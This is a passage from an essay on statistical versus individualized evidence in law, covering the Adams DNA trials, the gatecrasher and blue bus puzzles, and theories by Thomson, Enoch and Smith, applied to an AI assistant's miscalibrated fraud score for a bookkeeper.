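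The questions are strong evidence, since they raise the probability from 1 percent to 34 percent. But the man is still more likely to be honest than not, and the assistant's estimate of 0.9 is far too high. With the same likelihood ratio, 0.9 would be right only if about 15 percent of bookkeepers were falsifying invoices. That may be true of the staff at a company where money has gone missing, but it is hard to believe of everyone who asks an assistant about bookkeeping. The answer depends heavily on which of the man's many groups is used to set the starting probability.

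### English juries and Bayes' rule

Few jurors know Bayes' rule, which raises the question of whether courts should teach it to them. Defence lawyers in England tried to do so at Denis Adams's 1995 rape trial. According to the Open University, a DNA match was the only evidence linking him to the crime, and a prosecution expert put the chance of a random match at 1 in 200 million. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25, but Adams was 37. She did not pick him out of a line-up, and he had an alibi. Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* explains that his lawyers feared the DNA figure would overwhelm this other evidence, so they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show the jurors how to combine the two.

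Some invented figures show why the defence wanted the calculation. Suppose 200,000 other men could have committed the crime, and the alibi and the failed line-up together are 20 times as probable if Adams is innocent. Before the DNA match, the odds of his guilt are 1 to 4 million. A match probability of 1 in 200 million raises them to 50 to 1, a 98 percent probability of guilt. But the defence argued that the match probability might be as high as 1 in 2 million, which would make the odds only 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

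The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in *Regina v Adams* (1996), but said that using Bayes' rule "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The judges thought jurors should weigh evidence by common sense, and pointed out that each juror might choose different figures. After a retrial, the case returned to the Court of Appeal, which again rejected the method because it distracts jurors from their task, according to LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997).

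The judges had a point, because a juror has no data on how often innocent men have alibis, and any number she invents will make her conclusion look more exact than it is. But common sense also leads people into the prosecutor's fallacy. In July 1996, the same court offered a better solution in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which concerned a different Adams. It recommended telling jurors roughly how many men in the country would match the sample, perhaps "four or five", and letting them decide from the other evidence whether the defendant was the one who left it. In the invoice example, a judge could give the jury the main result of Bayes' rule without the algebra by saying that for every 50 guilty bookkeepers who ask these questions, about 99 honest ones do.

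### What calibration would cure

If the assistant were well calibrated, nine in ten of the users it scores at 0.9 would be falsifying invoices. In the example only about a third are, and a provider that discovered this could replace the 0.9 with 0.34.

The error could easily arise in training. Suppose that 15 percent of the conversations a developer used to build the check came from people who had committed fraud. With a likelihood ratio of 50, a score of about 0.9 would be correct for those conversations but too high for the provider's real users, of whom only 1 percent are falsifying invoices. The provider could discover the mistake by checking the scores against real outcomes, if it could learn them.

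Calibration alone does not make a score informative. If 1 percent of bookkeepers falsify invoices, a system that scores every bookkeeper at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the guilty from the innocent. Calibration can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose 1,000 users have a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are guilty. If 50 of the 1,000 are trainee auditors and only five of those trainees are guilty, the score is correct on average, but the trainees' rate of guilt is 10 percent, not 90.

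But suppose the provider solves all of these problems, and 0.9 is the right probability for this man given everything anyone knows. Many lawyers and philosophers think something can still be missing, even in a civil claim, where 0.9 is well above the standard of proof.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) gives the standard example. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should win a civil claim against him. But they could then win against all 1,000 spectators and collect an admission fee from each, although 499 had already paid.

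Cohen blames the assumption that the two sides' probabilities must add up to one, as if they were dividing a fixed amount of merit. He thinks courts should instead compare the strength of each side's case, and both cases can be weak. This fits the rodeo example well, since neither the organisers nor the spectator can offer any evidence about what he did.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, thinks the puzzle misdescribes how courts work. A claimant has to prove a particular wrongful act, and each of the 501 people who climbed the fence did so separately. The chance that this spectator committed a given one of those acts is only 1 in 1,000. This argument is less convincing if the organisers sue for an unpaid fee, since when or where he got in may not matter. It applies much better to the invoice example, because the assistant's 0.9 is the probability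 that the man is falsifying invoices in general, and a prosecutor normally has to say which invoice is false.

Schauer is not sure the law should always be so strict. If four women independently accuse a man of sexual assault and each accusation is 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that at least one is true is 99.8 percent, even though no single charge may be strong enough to convict him. Like the prosecutor's calculation in *Collins*, this one uses the product rule, so it depends on the accusations being independent.

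Schauer accepts that the blue bus problem is a real puzzle, because in it everyone knows which act is in dispute. The problem derives from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a bus forced a driver in Massachusetts into a parked car at night. She could not identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company with a regular line on that street. The court held that mathematical chances were not enough to prove the bus was the defendant's.

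In the version that philosophers discuss, the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Most courts would not hold it liable for an accident on that figure alone. But they could well do so if a witness said that the bus in the accident was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 70 percent of the time. The probability of error is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

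### Thomson's causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) proposes that the missing element is a causal link. In her version, a taxi causes the accident, and Red Cab operates six of the ten taxis in town that night. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them drove badly. Either fact would be "individualized" evidence against the company, but its share of the taxis is not, because the share neither explains the accident nor is explained by it, and the two have no common cause.

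Thomson thinks a just verdict needs something that would guarantee its truth, though jurors need not be certain that they have it. She does not claim that individualized evidence makes guilt more probable. She compares a jury to a man who believes his friend will lose a lottery because the friend holds only five of the 100 tickets. The man's belief is reasonable and may be true, but he does not know that his friend will lose, and he is lucky if he is right. A jury that finds Red Cab liable because of its share of the taxis is also lucky if it is right.

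In Thomson's criminal example, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that the first man fired it is 0.95. He certainly attempted murder, but Thomson thinks it would be wrong to convict him of murder on those numbers.

Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a witness may be lying, in which case there is no causal link between the colour of the taxi and what he says. A court that had no reason to doubt him would still be right to rely on him. Thomson's account partly answers this objection, because it requires jurors in a civil case only to think it more probable than not that the link exists, and an unchallenged witness gives them reason to think so.

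### Sensitivity and incentives

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) replace the causal link with sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If the bus had not been blue, the witness would probably not have said that it was, and the court would not have held the company liable. But the company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses, so a finding based on its market share would have been the same.

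Enoch and colleagues do not think this alone justifies the legal rule. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. In the first, courts convict only when they know that the defendant is guilty. The second is less respectable philosophically but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, more accurate system, and they call choosing the first a kind of fetishism.

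Their argument for the rule is about incentives. Suppose John stands outside a stadium and knows that 98 percent of the crowd inside have not paid. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. If courts insist on evidence such as a video of him climbing the fence, he can avoid punishment by paying. A later paper by Enoch and co-authors, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, stresses that their legal conclusions depend on the incentives, not on the theory of knowledge.

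The argument's proponents acknowledge that it is less decisive for companies. If courts always blame the Blue Bus Company for unidentified buses, its rivals have less reason to drive carefully. But if courts never accept market share as proof, no company pays when a victim fails to see the colour of the bus.

Smith's main objection is that sensitivity does not separate the cases correctly. He imagines a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one has paid. Joe is among the 100, and nothing else is known about him. If he stole the television on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home with nothing, and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but convicting him on it would still be wrong. If Joe is the one customer who paid, the same evidence is not sensitive. The court would have to know whether Joe was guilty to know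 whether the evidence was sensitive, so the test cannot help it decide.

### Evidence whose failure needs an explanation

Smith proposes a different test, called normic support. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was not, there must be a reason, for example that she lied or that another company copied the blue logo. If the company owns 90 percent of the buses and the bus was not blue, no special explanation is needed, because the bus was one of the other 10 percent.

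A court can apply this test without first deciding who is guilty. Smith intends it to supplement the ordinary standard of proof. Evidence can pass the test and still leave guilt too improbable for a conviction, for instance when a witness's testimony could be false for many different reasons.

DNA evidence is the hardest case for Smith's test. Sometimes police run a sample from a crime scene through a database and find a match with someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. If that person is innocent, the match may be a coincidence that needs no explanation, so Smith's test would block a conviction. Some courts have nevertheless convicted on little more than such a match. Smith leaves open whether this is a reason to reject the convictions or his test. He also concedes that he has not shown why normic support should matter to the law, whereas Enoch and colleagues have at least offered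 a practical reason for their rule.

### Whether all evidence is statistical

Some scholars reply that the distinction is an illusion because all evidence is statistical. We trust a witness, they say, only because people with good eyesight are usually right about colours. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Refusing to rely on it can lead to more errors. If a company runs 70 percent of the buses, a court that always blamed it for accidents with unidentified buses would be wrong in 30 of 100 cases, while a court that never did would be wrong in 70.

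Thomson accepts that statistics may underlie every belief about causes, including her belief that pressing a key makes a letter appear on the page. But she argues that such statistics affect how confident we can be that a causal link exists, and that a market share is not itself a causal link. She also argues that numerical evidence can be individualized. If the share of Black workers at a company is far below their share in the area, an intention to discriminate would explain both that figure and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figure is individualized evidence. Smith similarly argues that a witness's testimony does not become statistical evidence when an expert adds that such witnesses are right 70 percent of the time.

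Courts' reluctance to accept statistical evidence is a strong tendency, not a general rule of law. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts commonly accept such evidence in cases about harm from dangerous substances.

### The user's words and other people's patterns

The assistant's inference in the invoice example is hard to classify as either statistical evidence or evidence about the individual. It starts from the man's own questions, but the model learned what such questions usually mean from other people's writing. That does not make the inference purely statistical, since a witness also learns what a red taxi looks like from other taxis, and an accountant learns the signs of fraud at other companies.

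The questions are individualized evidence by Thomson's test, because if the man is falsifying invoices, that would explain why he asked them. They don't prove that he is, since studying for an exam would explain them too. The share of bookkeepers who commit fraud is like Red Cab's share of the taxis, since it would be the same whatever he had done. The 0.9 combines both kinds of evidence, and the number doesn't show how much each contributed.

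The provider could estimate how much the score depends on his questions by removing them and scoring the rest of what it knows about him. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.01, it depends almost entirely on what he asked. If it falls only to 0.8, it depends mostly on his occupation, city or hours of use. The score would then resemble the Austrian Post's party scores, which were the same for everyone in a marketing group.

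Even a score that depends entirely on the defendant's questions may not depend on his guilt. If he asked the questions in order to commit fraud, he would not have asked them had he been honest, so the inference is sensitive. If he is a trainee auditor, he would have asked them anyway. As in Joe's case, the court cannot tell which is true without first deciding whether he is guilty. Convicting people on such scores would also create poor incentives, because it would discourage questions more than fraud. A bookkeeper who falsified invoices could keep his score low by not asking an assistant about them, while an honest bookkeeper could raise his score by being curious.

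Smith's test gives the clearest answer, and that answer matches the distinction between stated and inferred data. If the man had falsely written "I changed the dates on six invoices", we would need an explanation, such as that he was drafting a novel or testing the assistant. If he only asked whether dates can be changed and turns out to be honest, there is little to explain, because honest people ask such things. Raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 would make his innocence less likely but no harder to explain.
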